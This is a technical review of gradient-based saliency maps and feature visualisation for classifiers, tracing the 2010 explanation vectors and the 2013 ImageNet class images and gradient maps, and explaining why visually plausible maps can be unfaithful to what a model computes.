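# Gradient and output visualisation as explanations of deep networks, and why visual assessment can mislead

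## What a saliency map is and what it could explain

A saliency map is an image that scores each pixel or region of an input by its importance to a machine-learning model's output. Software usually displays it as a heat map over the original photograph or scan, and viewers tend to read the bright areas as the reason for the model's decision. From about 2010, researchers made these maps to explain models whose inner workings nobody could read directly. Whether a bright area is the reason for a decision depends on how the map was computed and on what "reason" means.

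### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one number for each category it covers. The image is given as a list of brightness values, one per pixel, or three per pixel if the image is in colour. The number for a category is its class score, which many papers call a logit, and it can be positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If the only categories are "cat", with a score of 2, and "dog", with a score of 0, the probability of "cat" is 0.88.

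A class's probability can change even when its score does not. Lowering only the dog score to −2, for example, raises the probability of "cat" to 0.98. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used class scores when they generated images to represent a class. However, *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), allows either scores or probabilities as the starting point for a map.

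A neural network computes the scores in layers. Each layer is made of units, and each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. In many image networks that function is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear function, each score would be a weighted sum of the inputs, however many layers the network had.

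A training program sets the weights by repeatedly running labelled images through the network, measuring how far the outputs are from the labels, and shifting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The labels give only the class, so any pattern in the images that correlates with a label can end up in the weights, including ones no person would think relevant.

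### How one backward pass gives the gradient

The gradient is the list of rates at which a class score or probability changes as each input value changes slightly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which raising one pixel's red value from 232 to 233 lowers the network's output for "cat" from 96.5% to 96.4%. Estimating the whole gradient this way would take one run on the original image and another for each changed value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so it would need 150,529 runs. Backpropagation gets the same information from one forward run and one backward pass.

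A toy network with two inputs, a and b, is enough to show how. It has three ReLU units:

- h1 = ReLU(3a + b)
- h2 = ReLU(b)
- h3 = ReLU(a − b)

The score is S = h1 − 2·h2 + 5·h3. With a = 0.1 and b = 2, the forward run gives h1 = 2.3 and h2 = 2. The sum inside h3 is −1.9, so h3 = 0, and the score is 2.3 − 4 = −1.7.

The backward pass starts from the score, which changes at a rate of 1 with h1, −2 with h2 and 5 with h3. Each ReLU passes its rate back unchanged if its input sum was positive. The sum for h3 was negative, so a slight change in it has no effect on the score, and its rate becomes zero. Multiplying the remaining rates by the weights that lead back to each input and adding the results gives 1 × 3 = 3 for a and 1 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = −1 for b, so the gradient is (3, −1).

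Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, state the general rule, which is to multiply the weights and slopes along each path from an input to the score and then add the products. A large network has too many paths to trace separately, so backpropagation works back from the score one layer at a time. It computes how fast the score changes with each unit once and reuses that rate for everything that feeds into the unit, so a single pass covers every pixel. Training uses the same procedure to find how the error changes with each weight. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the procedure finds how the score changes with each pixel.

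The toy network therefore computes exactly S = 3a − b near this input. At a = 2 and b = 0.1, the unit h3 switches on and the formula becomes S = 8a − 6b, which has a different gradient. A gradient describes the model near one input and may be quite wrong about its behaviour at others.

Gradients can produce two kinds of image. For the first, a program starts with a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a chosen output, such as the score for "goose". The result represents the class as a whole rather than any particular photograph. The second is the saliency map, which shows how important each part of a given image is to the output. Its simplest form, the gradient map, shows the size of the plain gradient at each pixel, usually without its sign.

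### What would change the score, and what made it up

Take the toy score S = 3a − b again, at the same input.

| Input | Value | Gradient | Value × gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| b | 2 | −1 | −2 |

Ranking by the size of the gradient puts a first, because a small change in a moves the score three times as far as an equal change in b. Ranking by the products puts b first, and the products add up to the score of −1.7. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to changes in a and b, while the products measure how much each contributed to the score.

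Ancona and colleagues show the same reversal with an investor who puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another. The final capital is 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second, or $115,000. The investor should compare these rates when deciding where to put the next dollar, and they favour the second investment. But explaining where the $115,000 came from requires multiplying each rate by the amount invested, which shows that the first investment contributed $105,000.

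For images the difference can be large. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. A sensitivity map would mark the flowers, because changing those pixels could uncover more of the rooster and raise its score. The flowers are not evidence for a rooster, so a viewer who took the map as an explanation of the network's answer, "rooster", would be badly misled. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish asking what makes an image more or less a car from asking what makes it a car. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports a numerical check on a regression problem. For every feature with a linear effect, the plain gradient was close to one whatever the feature's value,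 so it could not show how much that value had added to a given prediction.

An input's contribution depends on the reference value it is compared with, so contribution is not always the right quantity to compute. In the table, b contributes −2 compared with b = 0. If we instead compare with typical values, and these are 1.9 for b and 0 for a, then b contributes −0.1 and a contributes 0.3, so a ranks first again. In images, zero usually means black, so a black pixel compared with zero gets a contribution of zero however much the network depends on it. Specifying a baseline input, which is a reference input that stands for the absence of information, makes the choice of reference explicit, but the choice still has to be made.

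Credit is also hard to divide when features interact. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, consider an output that switches on when either of two inputs is active. When both are active, removing one changes nothing, so whichever is removed first looks useless. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. But a map can still be simply wrong. Zhou and colleagues point out that highlighting features the model completely ignores is a bad explanation under any of the usual definitions.

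Terminology varies between papers, so anyone comparing them has to go by the formulas. Nielsen and colleagues note that the literature uses attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a "local" attribution and the product of gradient and input a "global" one, while *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses these labels for a linear model.

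### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never used, which could be worse than having no explanation.

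Zhou and colleagues describe a network that learns to detect cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre, which stamps the time in the corner of its images. Far more of the centre's patients have cancer, so the timestamp predicts the label and the network may come to depend on it. If it does, a faithful heat map will highlight the corner and look broken, while a radiologist will be satisfied with an unfaithful map that highlights the tumour.

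Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. When a map looks odd, either the method has failed or it has correctly exposed a fault in the model, and Mucsányi and colleagues point out that viewers cannot tell which by looking at the map. Ancona and colleagues expect this to bias viewers towards methods whose maps match their own expectations, and against methods that may reflect the network's behaviour more closely.

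Saliency maps usually can't be checked against known correct answers, as a classifier can be checked against labels. A person can say that a photograph shows a cat, but, as Yang (2019) notes in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, nobody knows which input features are important to the model. An outline of the cat can't serve as the correct map, because the network may have used the sofa. High accuracy doesn't reveal which features the model used either. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a model can classify a whole dataset perfectly without having learned the rule that produced the labels, so it designs both the data and the network by hand.

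Zhou and colleagues altered only the data, so that they would know in part what a network trained on it had to use. They took photographs of pairs of similar bird species, reassigned the labels at random, and then altered only the images that carried one of the two labels, such as by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture. The birds' appearance no longer predicted the label, so a network could do well only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy on test images. A correct map for such a network should place nearly all of its importance inside the altered region, but none of the five methods they tested did so consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates contributions by treating groups of features as present or absent. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of its importance there on average, compared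 with 40% for a random map.

This is fairly strong evidence against trusting maps by default, but it comes from artificial data in which a single clue determines the answer. On ordinary images, researchers must rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations of text models, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

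### What a viewer may want to learn

In the X-ray example, a doctor looking at a heat map may want to know whether this network uses the timestamp, whether timestamps correlate with cancer in these hospitals' records, or whether this patient has cancer. These are separate questions, and a good answer to one can be a poor answer to another.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, distinguish what the model does from what is true of the data. They studied Shapley values, which credit each feature with its average effect on the output as the features become known one at a time, in every possible order. To compute an output while some features are still unknown, a program has to fill them in, either by drawing values independently of the known features or by inferring them from those features. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records,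 without body mass index, to predict death within five years. Body mass index got no credit when they drew missing features independently, but it got some when they inferred them, because it is correlated with features the model used.

Which result is better depends on whether someone wants to understand the model or what it models. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model. In a simulation on real loan data, Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking that gives no credit to features the model doesn't use. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares far more about the disease than the model. In a simulation with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined the response, the ranking that spreads credit among correlated features found more of the 40.

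A gradient comes from the model's weights and a single input, so at best it is true to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method that estimates attributions from data and predictions alone, without access to the model, so it can only aim to be true to the data. Neither kind of result shows what would happen if someone intervened in the world. Sarpong and Commey list mistaking attributions for causal effects as a major source of misreading in high-stakes fields.

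A saliency map can help users spot wrong predictions without showing how the model made them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that draws a heat map over a text, highlighting random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that a map is faithful.

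## The 2010 explanation vectors: kernels, outliers and flat regions

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used gradients to explain single decisions by Gaussian processes, support vector machines and a nearest-neighbour classifier. None of these is a deep network, but Simonyan and colleagues later cited the work as a similar, earlier technique when they drew gradient maps for image networks. The 2010 paper's appendix is unusually informative because its models have only two inputs, so the data, the model's probabilities and the explanations can all be plotted side by side, which is impossible for a photograph.

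### The gradient of a class probability

For two classes, the explanation vector of an input is the gradient of the model's probability for the positive class. For more than two, Baehrens and colleagues use the gradient of the probability that the label is not the predicted one, so the vector points away from the predicted class.

Their main example is a Gaussian process classifier. For a new input, it computes a weighted sum f of the input's similarities to the training examples. The formula for similarity is the kernel. A common choice, the RBF kernel, falls off with distance along a bell curve, so each training example adds a bump to f, upwards or downwards, centred on itself. The classifier then turns f into a probability p, using its variance v, which is small near training examples and large far from them:

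p = Φ(f / √(1 + v))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at f = 0. Differentiating gives the explanation vector, with ∇ for the gradient and φ for the bell curve:

∇p = φ(f / √(1 + v)) × [∇f / √(1 + v) − f·∇v / (2(1 + v)^1.5)]

The factor in front shrinks as the model becomes more certain. If v is zero, the factor is about 90 times smaller at f = 3 than at f = 0. The last term comes from the change in uncertainty, so a feature can receive weight only because changing it moves the input away from the training data.

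In the first toy problem, the positive examples fill a triangle inside a square. A method that ranks features for the whole data set would correctly find both coordinates equally important. The explanation vectors also show local differences. Both coordinates matter along the hypotenuse and at the corners, but only one matters along each of the other two edges.

The vectors are also misleading near the outer border of the square. Far from any data, the model's probability returns to 0.5, so in a region of negative examples the vectors point outwards, away from the triangle. Baehrens and colleagues argue that these vectors are too short to see when drawn to scale, and so do not distort a ranking by size. But their second plot draws every arrow at the same length, which makes the misleading arrows as prominent as the rest.

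### A stand-in for models without probabilities

A support vector machine (SVM) also computes a weighted sum of kernels, but it uses only the sign. A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the closest training examples. To explain such models, Baehrens and colleagues build a stand-in from what statisticians call Parzen windows:

1. The original classifier labels the training inputs.
2. A Gaussian of width σ goes on each input.
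3. The probability of a class at any point is that class's share of the total height of the Gaussians there.
4. A search picks the σ at which the stand-in and the classifier disagree on the fewest inputs.

The explanation vector is the gradient of the stand-in's probability. Their formula for it is long, but it rearranges to

q(1 − q)/σ² × (mean of the other class − mean of the predicted class)

where q is the stand-in's probability for the predicted class, and each mean is an average of training inputs that gives more weight to the ones close to the input. Up to a scale factor, then, the explanation is a difference between two averages of training data.

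Baehrens and colleagues state that two classifiers that agree on all labels therefore get exactly the same explanation. This is a serious limitation when the aim is to learn how a particular model works. If the timestamps in the X-ray example marked every cancer scan and no healthy one, a classifier that relies on the timestamps and one that finds the tumour would get the same vectors. Using the classifiers to label extra inputs, such as healthy scans with a timestamp pasted in, could separate the two. Baehrens and colleagues note that the classifier can label any number of new inputs, but in their experiments they placed the Gaussians on the training data.

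Models that perform equally well often rely on different features. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared explanations of the ten best models for each of 81 data sets, using methods other than gradient maps. In one case, a feature ranked first for one model and eleventh of 20 for another, though their accuracy was nearly identical. Equally accurate models can still assign different labels, so this evidence applies to the stand-in only indirectly. But if two such models did assign the same labels, the stand-in would hide the difference between them.

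The method does show how one class can differ from others in several ways. In a trial on 150 iris flowers, a nearest-neighbour classifier separated *Iris versicolor* from *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica*. The explanation vectors showed that *setosa* petals were too small for *versicolor* and *virginica* petals were too large, a difference in sign that a single score for petal size would have hidden.

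### Twos and eights

For the digit experiment, Baehrens and colleagues trained an SVM on 16 by 16 pixel images of 47 twos and 53 eights. The SVM classified all 100 correctly, along with 95 of 100 test digits. The stand-in gave a different label from the SVM on 2% of the test digits. They drew each explanation vector as an image, followed by a row of altered digits made by moving the original in equal steps along the vector towards the other class.

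For some twos, the explanation vector showed the strokes that would complete an eight. For others it also marked strokes to remove. One "two" was a dash included in the data by mistake, and its vector showed what to add and remove. The vectors for test digits were less distinct, and some eights never turned into twos. Baehrens and colleagues conclude that the vectors give a better understanding of why the classifier made its decisions.

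The pictures are easy to read, but the rearranged formula shows that they reveal much more about how twos differ from eights than about the SVM. The SVM had labelled every training digit correctly, so the stand-in's labels were those in the data set. The picture for a two is an average of eights minus an average of twos, so it would show the missing strokes of an eight whatever the SVM relied on. The SVM could affect the picture only through the choice of window width and, for a test digit, through the predicted label, which decides which average to subtract.

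### Toxic substructures and the steroid exception

The chemistry experiment is better evidence, because the gradients came directly from a Gaussian process's probabilities. Baehrens and colleagues trained the model to predict whether a compound causes mutations in the Ames test, a standard laboratory test on bacteria. They had results for 6,512 compounds and described each by its counts of 142 molecular substructures. They trained the model on 2,000 compounds and computed explanation vectors for the other 4,512. The area under the model's ROC curve was 0.84, meaning it gives a random mutagenic compound a higher probability than a random non-mutagenic one 84% of the time.

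Chemists already knew that ten of the 142 substructures cause mutations and that five are protective, but the model was not given this information. Nine of the ten harmful substructures had mostly positive gradients, and all five protective ones had negative gradients. When Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 features from highest to lowest mean gradient, the harmful ones had a mean rank of 19, apart from one at rank 81, and the protective ones had a mean rank of 138. The exception, aromatic nitrosamine, occurred in very few compounds, and too few of these were in the training set for the model to learn its effect.

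Epoxides, one of the ten harmful groups, raised the predicted probability in almost all the non-steroid compounds that contained them, but in almost all steroids with an epoxide, the gradient was just below zero. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the harmful effect of epoxides, so the vectors recovered a real local exception that a global ranking would miss. A second harmful group, aliphatic nitrosamine, also seemed to matter less in steroids. Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier report of this, so it is a hypothesis to test in the laboratory.

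A molecule contains a whole number of epoxides, so the gradient only estimates how adding one would change the prediction. The check also compares the vectors with chemistry, not with the model, although agreement does suggest that the model had learned the chemistry and that the gradients revealed it.

### The choice of kernel

The appendix compares linear and RBF kernels on the same data from the earlier triangle example. With a linear kernel, f is a tilted plane, so neither f nor the explanation vectors can follow the triangle. With the RBF kernel, the vectors follow the triangle's edges. A viewer who saw only the vectors could not tell whether their pattern came from the data or from the choice of kernel.

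For a third kernel, the rational quadratic, Baehrens and colleagues deliberately chose a poor setting, and the model's surface developed small bumps. They observe that the arrows are disturbed at the bumps but the trends towards the positive class are still clear. The axis beside the surface runs only from 0.303 to 0.3042. The model therefore gives every point in the square about a 30% chance of belonging to the triangle, and with a cut-off at 0.5 it would never predict the triangle. Arrows drawn to scale would be barely visible, so the plot has presumably enlarged them. The explanation looks sensible even though the model is useless at that cut-off.

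### Two outlying training examples

Baehrens and colleagues then added two outliers to the triangle training data and fitted a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. Each outlier deformed the model over a surrounding area that depended on the kernel width, and the explanation vectors in that area changed too. They add that the vectors are more sensitive to a nearby outlier than the prediction is, because the vectors are derivatives.

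An outlier can reverse the sign of an explanation without changing the predicted class. Suppose the true probability rises with some feature at a rate of 0.2, and an outlying training example adds a Gaussian bump of height 0.1 and width 0.1. The bump is steepest one width from its centre, where its slope is (0.1/0.1) × e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. On the falling side, the total slope is 0.2 − 0.61 = −0.41, so the explanation has the wrong sign. The prediction at that point is off by only 0.06, so it might be 0.76 instead of 0.70, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. A bump half as wide would still move the prediction by at most 0.1, but its steepest slope would be 1.21.

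The same relation holds for Gaussian processes in general. Seitz (2022), in *Gradient-Based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models*, explains that the slope of a Gaussian process is itself a Gaussian process, whose covariance comes from differentiating the kernel. For an RBF kernel, this means that before any training data are included, the typical size of the slope equals the typical size of the function divided by the kernel width. Halving the width therefore doubles the typical size of the slope without changing that of the function.

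It also means an explanation can have error bars. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, derive them for regression models and for integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input. Error bars are useful where data are sparse, but they would probably not reveal an outlier. In the standard regression formula, with the kernel settings fixed, the variance depends on where the training inputs lie, not on their labels. A mislabelled example therefore narrows the error bars around it as much as a correct one does.

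As a remedy, Baehrens and colleagues propose replacing each gradient with the mean of the gradients in a box around the point. (SmoothGrad, a later method for deep networks, also averages gradients.) With a single feature, the mean slope over a window is the difference between the predictions at its two ends, divided by its width. At the point where the bump reversed the slope, a window 0.2 wide still gives −0.23, while one 0.6 wide gives 0.18, close to the true 0.2. The window has to be several times as wide as the bump, but they give no rule for choosing its size beyond saying that it should be appropriate. A wide window can also average away real local exceptions, which could include the steroids if they lay close to other compounds in the 142 features.

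Baehrens and colleagues point out that single outliers matter less for the chemistry results because the histograms and mean ranks pool thousands of compounds. But an outlier can still mislead a doctor or a loan applicant who wants an explanation of one decision.

### Curved boundaries, window width and flat regions

A more complicated pattern in the appendix has a disc of negative examples surrounded by positive ones, and a thin ridge of single positive examples. The Gaussian process's vectors followed all the curved boundaries closely and also followed small valleys that the model had introduced along the ridge.

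Baehrens and colleagues then trained an SVM on the same pattern and explained it through the stand-in, with three window widths:

| Window width σ | Explanation vectors |
| --- | --- |
| 0.00069 | Non-zero at the class boundaries, zero inside each class |
| 0.1 | Non-zero inside the classes too, pointing towards the other class |
| 1.0 | Only two directions left, some of them wrong |

The rearranged formula explains all three rows. When the window is very narrow, only examples of the predicted class carry weight at an input deep inside that class, so q is 1 and the factor q(1 − q) is zero. A window as wide as the whole square weights the training examples fairly evenly, so the two means hardly depend on the input, and their difference can only point in one direction or its opposite.

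The narrowest window matched the SVM's labels best. Baehrens and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the middle one, about 145 times as wide, may be more useful in practice, because users learn nothing from zero vectors. They acknowledge that the SVM is flat inside each class and that the wider window introduces a slope the SVM does not have.

A zero gradient can also occur where the probability is not flat. In another of the paper's examples, three clusters lie side by side, and the middle one belongs to a different class from the outer two. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at its centre, so the gradient there is zero, although the horizontal position decides the class. The gradient therefore cannot be used to rank the features at this point, which is arguably the most typical member of the class.

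For this case they use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change. Suppose the probability of leaving the middle class is 0.02 + 3a² near the centre, where a is the horizontal position and the vertical position has no effect. At a = 0 the gradient is zero in both directions, but the second derivative is 6 horizontally and 0 vertically. In general, the direction with the largest second derivative is the eigenvector of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalue, which here is horizontal. This direction has no sign, because moving left and moving right both raise the probability of leaving the class.

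The remedy fails if the probability is constant around the input, because the second derivatives are then zero as well. It would not help with the class score of a ReLU network either, since that score is exactly linear near almost every input and its second derivatives there are also zero. Baehrens and colleagues suggest measuring the distance to the class boundary instead, or the change when features are left out, but they expect both to need much more computation.

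A very confident prediction away from such a peak is a milder problem. The factor in front of the Gaussian process formula shrinks every entry of the vector by the same proportion, so the features keep the same ranking. A picture rescaled to full brightness would look the same for a confident prediction as for a doubtful one.

### Is the model wrong, or the explanation?

Baehrens and colleagues concede that a gradient near an outlying training example may not reflect the features that matter in reality. They argue that the model is wrong there and the gradient describes it correctly. This is true for vectors taken directly from a model's probabilities, and a faithful explanation of a faulty model may well look odd.

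The defence is weaker than it sounds. In the calculation above, the model predicted the right class and its probability was wrong by only 0.06, so a test of accuracy would have found no problem. Only the slope was badly wrong, and nobody had trained or tested the model on its slopes. Baehrens and colleagues knew that the model was wrong because they had put the outliers there, but a user with a single vector in 142 dimensions would not know. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the proposal to average. If the gradient at a point already describes the model correctly there, an average over a box instead describes the model's trend in the neighbourhood. The user may well want that trend, but then the original vector was the wrong thing to compute. The defence also does not cover the stand-in, since its gradients are not the model's.

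Slopes are similarly unreliable in small neural networks. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) derive a limit on how much the gradient can change when a network trains further on slightly altered data. The limit rises with the size of the alteration and the curvature of the network's nonlinear function, and falls with weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The proof needs simplifying assumptions, including a single hidden layer for part of it, but they found the same tendencies in experiments with five-layer networks on life expectancy, loan and income data. They concluded that standard training gives explanations with low stability. The networks they compared had similar accuracy, so accuracy did not show which explanations would remain stable.

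One way to act on the defence is to find the training examples responsible for an explanation. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2024) propose recomputing the explanation after each training example updates the model and attributing the change to that example. Averaging these changes over many passes and random starts identifies examples worth inspecting, including outliers. The procedure can be applied to any kind of explanation, but they tested it on counterfactuals (changes to an input that would reverse a decision), not gradients.

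Even a correct model can have a misleading gradient. Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, also co-wrote *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). It points out that following the slope from an input may lead to a nearby peak or trough on the same side of the class boundary, while the closest examples of the other class lie in quite a different direction. In its illustration, the gradient gives a large weight to an irrelevant feature, even though the data contain no outliers.

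## The 2013 ImageNet pictures: class images, gradient maps and DeconvNet

In late 2013, two groups published pictures meant to explain networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In November, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced the activity of units inside a network back to the pixels. They also covered parts of photographs to see how the output changed. In December, Simonyan and colleagues generated images to represent classes and drew gradient maps for single photographs.

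Both groups used convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters over their input. The responses of one filter form a grid called a feature map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs.

### Generating an image of a class

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the idea of generating an image to show what a unit does. The method searches all possible images with a fixed norm (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values) for the one that activates the unit most. It starts from random pixels, then repeatedly computes the gradient of the activation, moves the pixels a step in that direction and rescales the image. Erhan and colleagues had first considered collecting the real images that activate the unit most, but someone would then have to decide how many to keep, what they have in common and which part of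 each one matters.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 by 12 pixel patches of photographs. Most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, and each pattern activated its own unit and few others. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single pattern. They suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

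Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the class scores of an ImageNet network, with a penalty in place of the fixed size. The program looks for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the score of the chosen class, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the score of a ReLU network could keep rising as the pixel values grew without limit. The search starts from an image of zeros. Since the network was trained on photographs minus their average, zeros stand for the average photograph, and the program adds that average back at the end.

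Each step adds a small multiple of ∇S(I) − 2λI to the image. The search stops when the two terms cancel, so I = ∇S(I)/(2λ) and the finished class image is a scaled copy of the gradient at that same image. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the class image would be the weights drawn as a picture. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the search finds only a local optimum, and starting from a different image could produce a different result.

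Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the class probability, which can rise because the scores of other classes fall, and got less distinct images. The published images show several aspects of a class in one picture, and the only evidence that they represent the class is that people can recognise it. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes earlier images of this kind as less recognisable and adds several new penalties and constraints to make them clearer. These additions improve the picture without changing the network, so some of the clarity comes from the researchers' choices.

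### Tests of generated images

A simple check is to give a class image back to the network. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) did this in *VITAL* with images from two later methods that also maximise the class score. ResNet50, a common image network, assigned only 29% of the images from one method and 21% from the other to the intended class. The best result across the five networks they tested was 66%. They found that the images contained irrelevant features that misled the network. Maximising the score rather than the probability may also contribute to the misclassifications, since the search doesn't prevent another class from scoring even higher.

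Görgün and colleagues' method adjusts an image until its feature maps have a similar distribution of values to those of real photographs of the class. ResNet50 classified 99.9% of these images correctly, and the 58 participants in a user study found them much easier to understand. But because the method uses real photographs, a picture of a bird may include grass if most photographs of that bird do, even when the class score hardly depends on grass. For units inside the network, the researchers reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit. These weights come from an attribution method, so they depend on that method's assumptions.

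Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a class image activates the same units as photographs of the class. They measured the rank correlation between activations in each layer of Inception-V1, an older network used in many of these studies. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 as similar as photographs of different classes. The class images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and higher after that. A class image need not have natural colours and textures, so some difference in the early layers is harmless. But the mismatch continued into layers that respond to parts of objects, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

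Suppose the activations of two units range from 0 to 1, and both peak at the same picture of a goose. The generated image would be the same for both, even if one unit gave 0.9 to every photograph of a bird and the other gave 0.1 to everything except that picture. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs and values at a unit's maximum and minimum cannot guarantee a better prediction for a new image than guessing halfway between the two values. It cannot even guarantee that we can tell whether the activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. They also built networks whose generated images had nothing to do with their behaviour on photographs.

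The proof concerns guarantees, so generated images could still be informative about the networks that people train. Experiments with people suggest that they are, though less so than real photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that strongly or weakly activate a feature map in Inception-V1. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with real photographs (guessing would give 50%). People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than others. Real photographs, the simple alternative that Erhan and colleagues had set aside in 2009, therefore worked better at least for this task, which may favour them because the participants had to judge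 photographs.

Generated images should have an advantage when features usually occur together. Photographs that contain a dog's eye usually contain the rest of its face, so they cannot easily show which of the two a unit responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by showing participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and asking which would activate the unit more. Participants were right about 68% of the time with generated images, 66–67% with real photographs or other kinds of example, and 60% with no examples. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave 63%. So the generated images helped a little, but not more than the alternatives.

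Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses about nine networks. Real photographs were more helpful than generated images for every network tested with both, so their advantage is not peculiar to one old network. The units of newer networks were no easier to interpret. The researchers did not generate images for vision transformers, a newer design, because no generally accepted method existed.

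Neuroscientists can test generated images on the brains they study. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), researchers generated images to maximise a model's predictions of activity in chosen brain regions. When people viewed the images in a scanner, the targeted regions responded reliably. This is good evidence that the images activate those regions, but a strong response to an unusual image may not reveal what a region does with ordinary ones. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), a model predicted about four times as much activity in a face-selective region for a generated image as for a photograph of a face. The paper warns that this does not mean the model treats the generated image as a face in any everyday sense.

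Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to explore hypotheses about a network, not to confirm them, and always combining them with other methods.

### From a Taylor expansion to a gradient map

A class image gives no information about why a network classified a particular photograph as it did. For that, Simonyan and colleagues start from a model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, and take the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. The score of a deep network is not a weighted sum, but near a given photograph I₀ the first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one:

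S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w·(I − I₀), where w is the gradient of S at I₀

Collecting the constant terms gives w·I + b again, with b = S(I₀) − w·I₀. So each photograph has its own linear model, and the gradient map shows the sizes of that model's weights.

The derivation is sound, but it assumes that a large weight means an important pixel, although a weight measures sensitivity, not contribution. The approximation is also reliable only for small changes to the image, while a viewer usually wants to know what the score would be without the dog. Simonyan and colleagues add that the gradient marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, and they expect these pixels to lie on the object. This expectation may fail, as in the example of the rooster behind yellow flowers.

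Turning the gradient into a picture takes four steps:

1. A backward pass from the score of the top class gives three gradient values per pixel, one for each colour channel.
2. The program takes their absolute values.
3. It keeps the largest of the three.
4. It repeats this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph and averages the ten maps.

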